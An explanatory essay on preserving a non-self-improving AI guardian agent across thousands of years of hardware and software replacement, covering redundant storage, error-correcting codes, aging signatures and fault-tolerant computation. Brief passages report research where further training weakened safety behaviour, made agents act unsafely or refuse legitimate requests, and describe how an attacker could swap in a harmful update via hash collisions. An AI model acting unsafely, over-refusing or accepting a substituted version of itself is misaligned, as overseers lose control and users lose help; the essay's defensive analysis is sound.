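# Keeping an AI agent unchanged while its hardware and software are replaced over thousands of years

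## Why an agent that never improves itself must still be rebuilt

An AI guardian is an artificial agent whose lasting task is to protect humanity, mostly from disasters that new technology could cause. Writers on AI safety have proposed such agents since at least 2011, and several of the proposals include the unusual restriction that the guardian does not improve itself. Its makers set its goals and abilities once, and it then does the same job in the same way for centuries or longer. But its chips wear out, manufacturers stop making them, and the software around it goes out of use. To last for thousands of years, the agent would have to move many times to machines its makers never saw. Whether it can do that and remain the agent they built is mostly a question about computers and partly a philosophical one, and is separate from whether anyone should build a guardian.

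### The case for leaving it alone

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out what to do next. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against rapidly changing its general intelligence. Goertzel gave it a term of 200 years, an admittedly arbitrary figure that is more than twice the age of the electronic computer. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that would hold off the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence) "eternally". *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger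 and Green, 2019) defines an AI Nanny as a "non-self-improving global control AI system".

The restriction exists because nobody knows how to guarantee an AI system's goals. The problem of *alignment*, giving a system the goals its makers intend, arises again with every redesign. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that an AI system redesigning itself would face the same problem as its human makers. In his example, an AI built to maximise paper clips trains a more capable one and gives it an exact copy of its own objective. If that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, the new AI is a stronger rival with reason to eliminate the original. Salib concludes that a system able to recognise this danger but unable to solve it would have good reason to stay as it is.

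Experiments on current systems give this worry some support. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, collects studies in which further training weakened a model's safety behaviour or training on insecure code led to bad answers well outside programming. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raises the possibility that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". For example, if each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's goals, the chance that they survive a hundred redesigns is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent.

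The risk per step may not stay constant. According to the essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a trustworthy AI could build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, perhaps with new tools for reading the successor's internal workings, and that successor could do the same. If each generation checked the next one better, the total risk over many generations would be much lower. But there is little evidence about long chains. The representative studies that the survey compares run to 15 self-edits, 40 rounds of experience or 100 search iterations, and they mainly measure gains in ability. According to the survey, how well safety requirements hold up over longer sequences is an open question.

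According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, that programming a safe guardian already requires solving most of the hard problems of alignment. That seems right, and freezing the guardian only means that its makers face those problems once. They must then preserve it, and small errors in preservation can add up over many steps too. But a migration (any move of the agent to new hardware or software) is easier to check than a redesign. The migrated agent should act the same as its predecessor, so its keepers can run the old and the new side by side and compare them. After a redesign, a difference between the two proves little, because the new agent is supposed to act differently.

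### What wears out

Processors wear out even though they have no moving parts. Electric current gradually shifts metal atoms in the wiring, and the thin insulating layers in the transistors break down. Data-centre operators commonly plan to replace a server after five or six years. Even if each machine lasted ten years, running an agent for 5,000 years would require 500 replacements.

The guardian's keepers can replace a part with an identical one only while somebody still makes it. Manufacturers produce a given chip for some years and then switch the factory to newer designs. The keepers could stockpile spares, but spares deteriorate in storage too, and a stockpile large enough for millennia is hard to imagine. Sooner or later the replacement will be a different chip, which may not be able to run the old program's instructions. It will also need its own version of the operating system, the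 software that manages a computer's hardware for every other program, and new operating systems eventually drop support for old programs.

AI companies already face a small version of this problem. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, meaning the numbers that training set in its neural network, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but only if someone also has a program that can run them and a machine that can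 run the program.

### Source code, compilers and machine code

A processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or skipping to another place in the program if a result is zero. Each instruction is a pattern of bits (binary digits), and a program in this form is called machine code. Different families of chips use different patterns, so the processor in a typical phone cannot run machine code written for a typical desktop computer.

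People usually write source code, which is text in a programming language, rather than machine code. One line of source code, such as "total = price + tax", may stand for several machine instructions. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code for one kind of processor. It may reorder steps, drop steps whose results nothing uses, or choose among equivalent instructions, so two compilers, or two versions of one compiler, can produce different machine code from the same source. A faulty compiler can also put an error into the machine code that people can't find by reading the source. The compiler is itself a program that had to be compiled, and it also needs a machine to run on.

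When the old machine has to be replaced, the agent's keepers have two main options. They can port the agent, which means rewriting or recompiling its source code for the new machine, and then they depend on the programmers and the compiler to preserve its behavior. Or they can leave the machine code unchanged and run it on an emulator, which is software that imitates the old machine. They then depend on the emulator being accurate, and the emulator will itself need to be ported, or run on another emulator, when the next machine arrives.

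### The layers of a learned agent

In ordinary software, people wrote down more or less everything the program does. A learned agent owes much of its behaviour to numbers that nobody chose individually. A guardian built like present AI agents would have at least these layers:

- The weights, often many billions of them. Together with the program that runs them, they determine the network's outputs.
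- The network architecture, which is the plan of the calculation: how many stages there are, and which weights multiply which inputs at each. Without it the weights are a very long list of numbers with no use.
- The inference program, which loads the weights, carries out the plan on a given input and returns a result. It usually relies on further libraries of code written for one make of chip.
- The arithmetic. Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after each operation, so the number format and even the order of a long addition can alter the last digits of the result.
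- The sampling settings. A language model produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. These settings tell the program whether to take the likeliest fragment or draw one at random, and how adventurous the draw should be.
- The standing instructions, a text that the program puts in front of every input to set out the agent's role and limits.
- The accumulated memory: notes, records and past decisions that the agent stores outside its weights and consults later.
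- The links to sensors and tools, including data feeds, databases and machinery, together with the permissions that govern their use.

Changing even the later items on the list, which can seem secondary, can change what the agent does. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes two ways an update can do harm. A change to the weights may weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a change to the surrounding software may alter tool permissions, safety records or the order of actions. In one set of experiments the survey cites, agents that learned from records of harmless completed tasks became more likely to act unsafely, while those that learned from records of refusals became safer but also more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

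How much of an agent is stored in each layer depends on its history. The essay *Model weight preservation* holds that in current language models the weights encode most of a model's psychology, and that what a model picks up in conversation is small by comparison and is kept in temporary calculations or external memory. That is probably true of a chatbot. A guardian with a thousand years of its own records would be different, because it might use those records in every decision.

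### The argument that goals can last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the fullest case that a digital agent's goals could survive for very long periods. It examines whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could pursue fixed goals for millions or even trillions of years.

The argument starts with how a goal is stored. Writing preserves little of what people thought. Nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created, because they did not record enough of their views. But if an AI system had spent a long time learning what its founders meant, in awkward cases as well as plain ones, later generations could start up the stored system and ask it. A complex goal would then be stored as a large quantity of data, and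 preserving the goal would at least partly mean preserving that data.

Storing digital data redundantly lets it survive damage. If a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping over some period, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote cuts the chance of error to about three in a million, because two copies must flip. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. The chance of failure falls exponentially as copies are added. Other codes are much more efficient than repetition. The noisy-channel coding theorem, a result in information theory, shows that for long enough messages they can make the error rate as low as one likes using a fixed multiple of the original storage. Finnveden and colleagues point readers to a calculation of the extra space needed to preserve data for a billion years.

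Calculations also need protection, because an error in one step carries into the next. The simplest remedy is to break the work into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. Based on results by John von Neumann and Nicholas Pippenger, a computation of *w* operations needs a number of machines per step that grows only in proportion to log(*w*), so the total work is proportional to *w* log(*w*). A computation a million times longer therefore needs only a fixed number of extra machines at each step.

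An earthquake or a fire can still destroy a whole site. The remedy is to keep copies of everything at many distant sites and rebuild any site that fails from the others. They argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the information, and they describe this part of their case as solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be kept faithful to the stored goals, and they put the chance that a trillion-year stable society is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

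The argument assumes that the agent's data are discrete. This is its easiest assumption to grant, because almost all present AI systems use discrete numbers, and a digital machine can imitate an analogue one to any desired precision. The assumption matters because a bit is either 0 or 1, so a machine can restore a slightly weakened signal to the right value before it decays further. A machine can't correct a continuously varying quantity this way, because there is no fixed set of values to restore it to.

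The assumption that copies fail independently is harder to justify. The figures for three and five copies come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if that assumption holds. Finnveden and colleagues accept it for small hardware faults but reject it for larger events, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its bits together. Engineers call a single event or flaw that defeats several supposedly independent copies a common-cause failure. Keeping the copies far apart protects against meteors, but not against a design fault in a chip that every site uses or a bug that is copied with the software to each new site.

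The argument also depends on a functioning civilisation, or at least an institution with power, factories and the means to replace what breaks. "AGI and Lock-in" cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. At a constant rate, that is roughly 1 per cent over 10,000 years, and the paper expects an AI-run civilisation to be sturdier than a human one. It expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. Stagnation would also make hardware easier to replace, since the same factories could go on making the same chips. Copying software to an identical machine is straightforward, but in a world that keeps inventing things, the agent may have to move to a new kind of machine, and somebody must first decide what counts as running it correctly.

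Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of error correction. It keeps stored data intact and makes programs run as written, but it does not prevent changes that arise when a program works correctly. An agent that acts in the world has to learn about it. If the agent's goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem not to be, learning could shift them even if no bit is ever corrupted. A gradual departure from the original's behaviour or goals is called drift.

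Whether a guardian is "unchanged" after a migration therefore depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether the bits are the same, which keepers can check by comparing files. The second is whether the computation is the same. Identical files can give different results on a different chip, so keepers must also compare what the machines do with them. The third is whether the agent is the same, which depends on which differences in behaviour matter, how much of the agent lies in its memory, and what sort of thing the keepers are trying to preserve. *Model weight preservation* distinguishes the model as an abstract pattern, a particular piece of hardware that runs it, and the thread of a single conversation, and compares saving the weights to saving a person's DNA. The essay is about whether an AI system with interests of its own would survive. The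 people whom a guardian protects would have the more practical concern of whether the agent on the new machine will still do what the first one would have done.

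## Keeping the stored bits intact

An agent's weights, programs and instructions are files, and no storage medium in common use keeps files intact for thousands of years unattended. Archives therefore rely on a cycle of maintenance. The keepers first encode the data, adding redundant information that lets them rebuild damaged parts, and send the encoded data to several distant sites. Each site regularly reads everything it holds and recalculates a checksum for every block, a process engineers call scrubbing. A checksum is a short number computed from the data, such as the last few digits of the sum of all the bytes. If a block's checksum no longer matches the one on record, the site rebuilds the block from the redundant information or fetches a good copy from another site. Before the medium wears out, the keepers copy everything to a new one, check the result, and only then discard the old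 one.

Data can outlast every device that holds them. Li, Miller and Long (2012) point out in *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* that data survival differs from storage reliability, because data typically sit in more than one storage system at a time.

### Codes and hash trees

The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times and reads it back by majority vote, so a 1 stored as 111 and read back as 101 still counts as a 1. This triples the storage needed and can correct one error in each group of three.

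Reed-Solomon codes, which Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published in 1960, need much less space. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. The encoder treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, and extends the line to positions 3 and 4, where the heights are 7 and 9. It then stores 3, 5, 7 and 9 on four different disks. Two points determine a straight line, so if any two disks fail, the 3 and the 5 can be recovered from the other two. The code can also correct one wrong number when nobody knows which one is wrong. If the 7 turns into an 8, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four.

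For longer data, the encoder uses a polynomial curve instead of a line, and arithmetic that keeps every value within a fixed number of bits. With ten pieces of data and four extra pieces, the data can be recovered after any four of the fourteen are lost. This takes 1.4 times the original storage, whereas repetition would need five full copies to survive any four losses.

A hash tree finds damage quickly but doesn't repair it. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. For a file split into four blocks, A, B, C and D, the keepers hash each block, then hash A's and B's hashes together, then C's and D's, and finally hash those two results into a single "root". Two sites that hold the file can check it by comparing only their roots. If the roots differ, the sites compare the two hashes below,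 follow the one that differs, and reach the bad block one step later. For a billion blocks this takes about 30 steps.

### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden and colleagues refer readers to a storage calculation by Finnveden. It covers a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and assumes that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day. That rate is for working memory, which is more volatile than most long-term storage. In the calculation, the system resets all copies of each bit once a day to the value that most of them hold.

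A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. With one copy, a bit flips about 5.5 times on average in that time, and the chance that it never flips is e⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4 per cent. With three copies, two have to flip on the same day to cause an error, and the chance of that is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²² a day. Over a billion years, that still gives about two million wrong bits in a petabyte. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. The chance of that is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ a day, and the chance that the whole petabyte survives is about 99.99 per cent.

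A guardian needs thousands of years rather than a billion, and the same arithmetic gives much smaller errors over the shorter period:

| Copies of each bit | Damage to a petabyte after 10,000 years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 440 billion flips | data effectively random |
| 3 | about 20 wrong bits | about 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | one chance in a billion of any error | one chance in 10,000 of any error |

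Most of this protection comes from the daily repair. If the keepers made five copies and left them unrepaired for 10,000 years, flips would accumulate, and about 13,000 bits would be wrong in at least three of the copies.

Finnveden then duplicates whole sites. If each of five sites has a 0.001 chance of being destroyed on a given day, and the keepers replace a destroyed site within a day, the probability that all five are destroyed on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening is about 0.04 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

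Keeping 25 copies takes little storage for something this important. A network with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so all 25 would fit on two 26-terabyte hard drives, though keeping them on so few drives would defeat the purpose of having many copies. The estimate leaves out mistakes in the majority vote itself, which redundant computation has to control. It is also sensitive to the speed of repair. If replacing a site took thirty days instead of one, the expected time until all five were gone would fall from 2.7 trillion years to about 3.4 million.

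### When copies fail together

The figure for five sites leaves out common-cause failures. Suppose a shared cause has a 10⁻¹² chance each day of destroying all five at once, which is about once in 2.7 billion years. The chance of total loss over a billion years is then 1 − e⁻⁰·³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent for independent failures. A sixth site would cut the independent risk a thousandfold but would not change the 31 per cent.

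This particular cause would hardly matter over 10,000 years, since its total probability would be about four in a million. But real shared causes are probably much more common. To keep their contribution below 1 per cent over 10,000 years, the keepers would have to make them rarer than once in a million years, and nobody has run a computer system long enough to show that it meets that standard.

Past failures suggest where shared causes come from. *A fresh look at the reliability of long-term digital storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) describes a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work passed to a backup site across the river, but the chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the backup, which eventually stopped too. In another case, a company closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to a second laboratory. Few people knew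 about the tapes, and by the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell what was on which tape. Encryption can have a similar effect. If every site encrypts its copy with the same key, losing that key makes all the copies useless.

An administrator who can delete every copy is also a shared cause of loss. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend putting different organisations in charge of the copies and using different hardware and software at each site. A guardian's sites would hold identical files but use different programs to store and repair them. Otherwise a bug in the repair program could overwrite good copies with bad ones everywhere.

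### Faults that nobody notices

A disk that stops working is easy to notice. A block that has quietly gone bad may stay bad for years, until someone tries to read it, and by then the other copy may have failed too. Baker and colleagues call this a latent fault, and they built a simple model of its effect on data kept in two copies. When latent faults are the main danger, the average time until both copies are bad is roughly

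T = α × L² / D,

where L is the average time before a copy suffers a latent fault and D is the average time needed to find and repair it. The factor α allows for shared causes. It is 1 if faults are independent, and smaller if one fault makes another more likely.

For a disk with a rated life of 1.4 million hours, and assuming latent faults are five times as common as visible ones, the model gives an average time to data loss of 32 years without scrubbing. Scrubbing three times a year reduces D, the average time to detect a latent fault, to 1,460 hours, half the interval between checks. This raises the average time to data loss to 6,129 years. If faults are correlated, with α at 0.1, it falls to 613 years.

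Even an average of 6,129 years before data loss would not be enough for a guardian. The model treats loss as equally likely in every year, so a pair of disks with that average would have a 56 per cent chance of losing its data within 5,000 years. In the model's version for many copies, each extra copy on this type of disk multiplies the data's expected life by about 4 million if faults are independent, but by only 10 at the strongest correlation the paper considers.

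Recent field data make the example look optimistic. The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reported that its hard drives failed at an annual rate of 1.36 per cent in 2025, across 344,196 drives of 30 models. The rated life in the example implies only about 0.6 per cent a year. With Backblaze's rate in the formula and the other assumptions unchanged, the average time to loss with scrubbing and independent faults drops from 6,129 years to about 1,300. The drop is large because the formula squares L, so halving the reliability of the disks cuts the expected life of the data to a quarter. The new figure is rough, because Backblaze's rate counts failures of whole drives and doesn't measure how often data go bad silently.

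Baker and colleagues concluded that money is usually better spent on additional independent copies, frequent checks and automatic repair than on better disks. At 2005 prices, a high-grade disk cost about 14 times as much per byte as an ordinary one, but reduced the expected number of unrecoverable bit errors over five years only from eight to six.

Reading one row of working memory many times can also flip bits in neighbouring rows. In laboratory tests, *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) found up to five cells that flipped in a single row over 10,000 measurements, even with a 10 per cent safety margin. At the worst observed rate, the paper estimated the probability of an error that common error-correcting codes cannot fix at between 1.5 and 5.7 in 100,000, depending on the code. It also called for tests with millions or billions of measurements before anyone draws firm conclusions.

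These results weaken the assumption that small errors are independent, though they give little information about how often memory fails in ordinary use. Bit flips from this cause depend on how a program uses the memory and can occur close together. Keepers who store five copies of a bit should therefore put them on different chips, preferably of different designs.

### Glass and DNA

Some media might survive without this maintenance. A laser can write data as tiny marks inside a plate of quartz glass, which withstands water, heat and magnetic fields. Chemists can write data as a sequence of the four bases of synthetic DNA, which holds a lot of data in very little material and keeps well if it is cold and dry. Natural DNA has survived in frozen ground for more than a million years, though only in short, damaged fragments.

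Passive media would be most useful after an interruption. A glass plate in a vault could outlast a war or a century of neglect that stopped every data centre, and nobody can alter it over a network. But if it degrades, nothing restores it until someone takes it out and copies it. Regular checks are also awkward. Baker and colleagues pointed out that checking tapes and other off-line media means fetching, mounting and handling them, and each step can cause damage. Reading data stored in DNA usually uses up part of the sample.

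Claims about lifespan need some caution too. Sellers advertised CD-ROMs as reliable for decades, sometimes for 75 to 100 years, but studies found that many lasted only two to five years. There are better physical reasons to expect glass to last, and researchers can speed up its ageing with heat, but nobody has observed an etched plate for a thousand years. A future reader would also need a machine to read the marks, and instructions for turning them back into files.

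Passive storage suits the parts of the guardian that never change, such as its weights and original program. It suits a growing memory less well, because each addition needs a new plate or a new batch of DNA. The guardian should probably run from actively maintained storage, with a few passive copies kept as well. Extra copies help most when they fail from different causes, as active and passive storage would.

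### Accident and tampering

Checksums can detect accidental damage, but a person who wants to change the guardian can easily work around them. If the checksum is a sum of bytes, the attacker can add 1 to one byte and subtract 1 from another, and the sum stays the same. More elaborate checksums catch more accidents, but an attacker can still calculate a change that doesn't alter them.

A cryptographic hash is designed to make it infeasible to find an altered file with the same hash as the original. SHA-256, the most widely used one, produces 256 bits, so without a shortcut an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ altered files to match a given original's hash. But the hash protects the file only if the person checking it has the right hash. If an attacker can replace both the file and the hash stored beside it, the altered file will pass the check.

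A digital signature deals with that case. The makers of the file keep a secret number, the private key, and use it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a new signature requires the private key. The keepers have to protect the private key from thieves and make sure that later generations know which public key is genuine, neither of which is easy over centuries.

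Majority repair can also spread tampering. If an attacker makes the same change to three of five copies, the system will overwrite the two good copies to match. Each site should therefore check a signature before accepting a repair and keep the replaced version for some time.

### How hashes and signatures age

A checksum detects accidental damage to a file as well after a thousand years as on the first day, because accidental errors do not become harder to detect. Hashes and signatures can also detect deliberate tampering, but this protection weakens as mathematicians find better attacks and computers get faster. SHA-1, a hash function that the US government adopted in 1995, was for years a standard way to identify files. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

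Such a pair is called a collision, and it is easier to produce than a forgery of an existing file because the attacker chooses both files. A dishonest contributor could use one against a guardian by preparing a harmless update and a harmful one with the same hash, getting the harmless one approved, and later substituting the harmful one. A collision would not let anyone replace weights that honest makers had hashed before the attack existed. That would require a second file matching a hash the attacker did not choose, which nobody has shown how to produce, even for SHA-1.

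Signatures fared worse than hashes in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was under consideration as a US standard but not in use. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. HAWK had been through two years of expert review. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then took about 60 hours to find an unexploited symmetry in the underlying mathematics. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the intended security.

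Later results came closer to systems that people rely on. In December, Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new work from Anthropic weakens the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for encryption. The work does not break either standard in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found other weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but they support a faster move to the quantum-resistant standards as the remedy. Those standards replace encryption and signature methods, not hash functions, so the weaknesses probably affect encryption, signatures or both.

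The year's findings on hash functions were much milder. Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended collision attacks to a version of SHA-256 cut from 64 steps to 37. The previous record of 31 steps had stood for more than a decade. The margin is shrinking but still wide, so long-lived archives should favour signature schemes built only from hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, a US standard since 2024.

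If keepers renew old evidence in time, it can outlast the method that produced it. A timestamp is a signed statement that a file with a certain hash existed on a certain date. Before the signature method fails, the keepers get a new timestamp that covers the old one and uses a stronger method. A later reader checks the newest timestamp with methods that still work. This confirms that the previous timestamp existed before anyone could feasibly forge it, and the reader can repeat the check back to the first. Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, specifies this procedure. Renewal is quick if only the signature method is weakening, because the new timestamp needs to cover just the old one, but if the hash function is weakening, the keepers must read and rehash all the data.

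The danger is that a method fails without warning. SIKE, another candidate for the US standards, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. If the keepers learn of a break after attackers do, a new timestamp can't prove which version of a file came first. They can reduce this risk by using two signature methods based on unrelated mathematics, so that both would have to fail before the next renewal. They also have to be able to replace the methods, so the program that checks signatures can't be one of the guardian's frozen parts. Whoever controls that program's replacement could approve a false guardian.

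The keepers would not need signatures to check the weights and the original program, which never change. The root of a hash tree covering both is only 64 characters long in SHA-256, so they could print it in thousands of books and carve it into stone in many countries. But the guardian's memory keeps growing. The keepers would have to hash and date each addition, and would need working signatures for as long as they did so.

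## Computing correctly on machines that fail

A perfect copy of the guardian's weights is little use if the processor multiplies them wrongly. A checksum can show that a stored file has changed, but a processor produces new numbers, and there is no record of the right answers to check them against. Engineers therefore run the same calculation on separate machines and compare the results. Two machines are enough to reveal an error but not to show which of them made it, so a system usually needs at least three to keep working after a disagreement.

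### Three units and a voter

In triple modular redundancy, three identical units do the same calculation on the same input. A voter, which is a simple circuit or a short program, compares the results and passes on the one that at least two units produced. If one unit's result differs, the system continues with the majority's result while the keepers restore the faulty unit. After a passing fault, such as a flipped bit, they restart the unit and copy the current working data to it from a healthy one. If the unit is broken, they replace it before copying the data. For a guardian, the copied data would include its memory, because a unit that calculated wrongly may also have recorded something false.

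Suppose each unit has probability r of working throughout some period, and that failures are independent. The system works if all three units do, which has probability r³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding these gives

R = 3r² − 2r³.

If r is 0.9, R is 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. If r is 0.5, R is also 0.5, and below that three units are less reliable than one.

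Without repair, r eventually falls below 0.5. If each unit fails at a constant rate of L per year, a single unit lasts 1/L years on average. With three units, the first failure comes after 1/(3L) years on average, because any of the three can fail. The system then needs both remaining units to work, and the next failure comes after a further 1/(2L) years on average. The three-unit system therefore lasts 5/(6L) years on average, 17 per cent less than a single unit.

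Repair changes the result completely. Suppose the keepers take 1/M years on average to repair a failed unit. Let T be the average time until the system loses its majority, starting with three working units, and let S be the same starting with two. Then T = 1/(3L) + S. With two units working, the next event is either another failure, at rate 2L, or a completed repair, at rate M. It comes after 1/(2L + M) years on average, and with probability M/(2L + M) it is a repair, which brings the system back to three working units. So S = 1/(2L + M) + T × M/(2L + M), and solving the two equations gives

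T = (5L + M)/(6L²).

For units that fail once in ten years and take a day to repair, L is 0.1 and M is 365. Three units then last about 6,100 years on average, compared with 8.3 years without repair. Five units can lose two and still have a majority. If the keepers can repair two at the same time, five units last about 4.4 million years.

A guardian would need five units rather than three, because over 5,000 years the three-unit system has a 56 per cent chance of losing its majority at least once, and the five-unit system about 0.1 per cent. After such a loss, the agent could stop working or act on a wrong result until its keepers restarted it from stored copies. These figures also assume that units fail independently and, as with storage, a shared cause of failure would probably be the larger risk.

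### Voters that also fail

The formula for R treats the voter as perfect. If the voter works with probability v, the whole system works with probability v(3r² − 2r³), so it can never be more reliable than its voter. Designers often accept this because a voter is far simpler than a computer. They can instead use three voters, each of which receives all three results and supplies one unit in the next stage of the calculation. A faulty voter then spoils only one of the next stage's three inputs, and the next vote removes the error.

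In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines in which every part can fail at random, including the parts that correct errors. He showed that such a machine can still compute reliably if its parts fail rarely enough. Take a majority gate, a component that outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have, and suppose it gives the opposite value with probability e. If each input is independently wrong with probability p, the output is wrong with probability

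p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

When each component has a 1 per cent chance of error, repeated voting holds the error on each wire at about 1.03 per cent, however many stages the signal passes through. Without voting, a signal that passed through 100 such components would be wrong 43 per cent of the time. If the chance of error is above one in six, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the signal degrades until it is right only half the time. A complete machine has to calculate as well as vote, which lowers this threshold.

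Von Neumann's design carries each signal on a bundle of wires, so that a few wrong wires don't matter. As with stored copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the bundle grows. If the chance that a step with n copies fails is about e⁻ᶜⁿ, where c is a constant, then the chance that any of w steps fails is about w times that. To keep this total fixed, n has to grow only in proportion to log(w), the overhead that Finnveden and colleagues cite. They note that the voting itself can fail, but that a designer can make it unlikely to fail in much of the hardware at once. They add that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few systems use such methods.

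### Units that send conflicting values

Voting works only if the healthy units start from the same inputs. A faulty unit can prevent this by sending different values to different neighbours. A worn circuit may do this by accident if it produces a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors.

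Three units cannot reliably overcome one such fault. Suppose unit A is faulty and sends its sensor reading as 1 to B and 0 to C. B and C then exchange the values they received, and C reports a 0. B would receive the same messages if A had sent 1 to both and C were faulty, so B can't tell which unit to ignore.

A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each send the other two the value they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A is faulty, the other three all hold the same set of values and reach the same result. If D is faulty, B and C still have two good copies of A's reading. Tolerating f Byzantine faults takes 3f + 1 units, so one fault takes four units and two faults take seven. Signing messages digitally reduces the number, because no unit can then misreport what another one signed. However, the keepers would have to replace the signature method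 as it aged.

This requirement could greatly shorten the lifetimes calculated above. Five units can outvote two ordinary failures but can tolerate only one Byzantine fault. If every fault were Byzantine, the average life of the five-unit system would fall from 4.4 million years to about 1,800, and the keepers would need seven units to bring it back above a million. Most faults are probably not Byzantine, so the true figure would lie in between. But even if Byzantine faults were rare, a guardian running at several distant sites would need an agreement procedure. Healthy copies that received the same reports in a different order could reach different decisions, and an attacker who captured one site could deliberately send conflicting messages.

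### Processors that miscalculate without warning

A processor can give wrong results while appearing to work normally. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core made matching errors when it encrypted and decrypted data, so a test on that core alone would pass, but no other machine could read what it had encrypted. In the same year, Meta engineers traced missing files to a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Engineers call such errors silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch them, because the number is already wrong when it reaches the memory.

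Silent data corruption also affects AI training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that such corruption interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training. For their own experiments, they obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy server, ran the same training on both, and compared the results.

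The faults varied widely. When the researchers checked individual parts of the network, three of the servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation. One server trained correctly for 450 steps before its first error. Another erred only rarely when the researchers compared every intermediate result, but on every step when they compared less often. They think the extra comparisons made the fault rarer by leaving the processor less busy, so frequent checks can hide a fault.

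During the initial training, the loss (the measure of error that developers watch) stayed almost identical on the faulty and healthy servers even as the models' weights drifted apart. When the researchers trained a finished model further on particular tasks, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, but one produced a model that scored zero on a reading test.

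A guardian whose weights never change avoids this danger. An error while the agent is running affects one output and then disappears, unless the agent acts on it or writes it into its memory. Direct evidence about such errors is scarcer, because most studies of running models use artificial faults, which Ma and colleagues warn may differ from real ones.

Training research often uses artificial faults too. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults because experiments on faulty hardware are rarely feasible. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the immediate size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, since some errors fade as training proceeds while others bias later updates. Similarly, a small false entry in a guardian's memory might do more damage, if later decisions rely on it, than an obviously garbled output.

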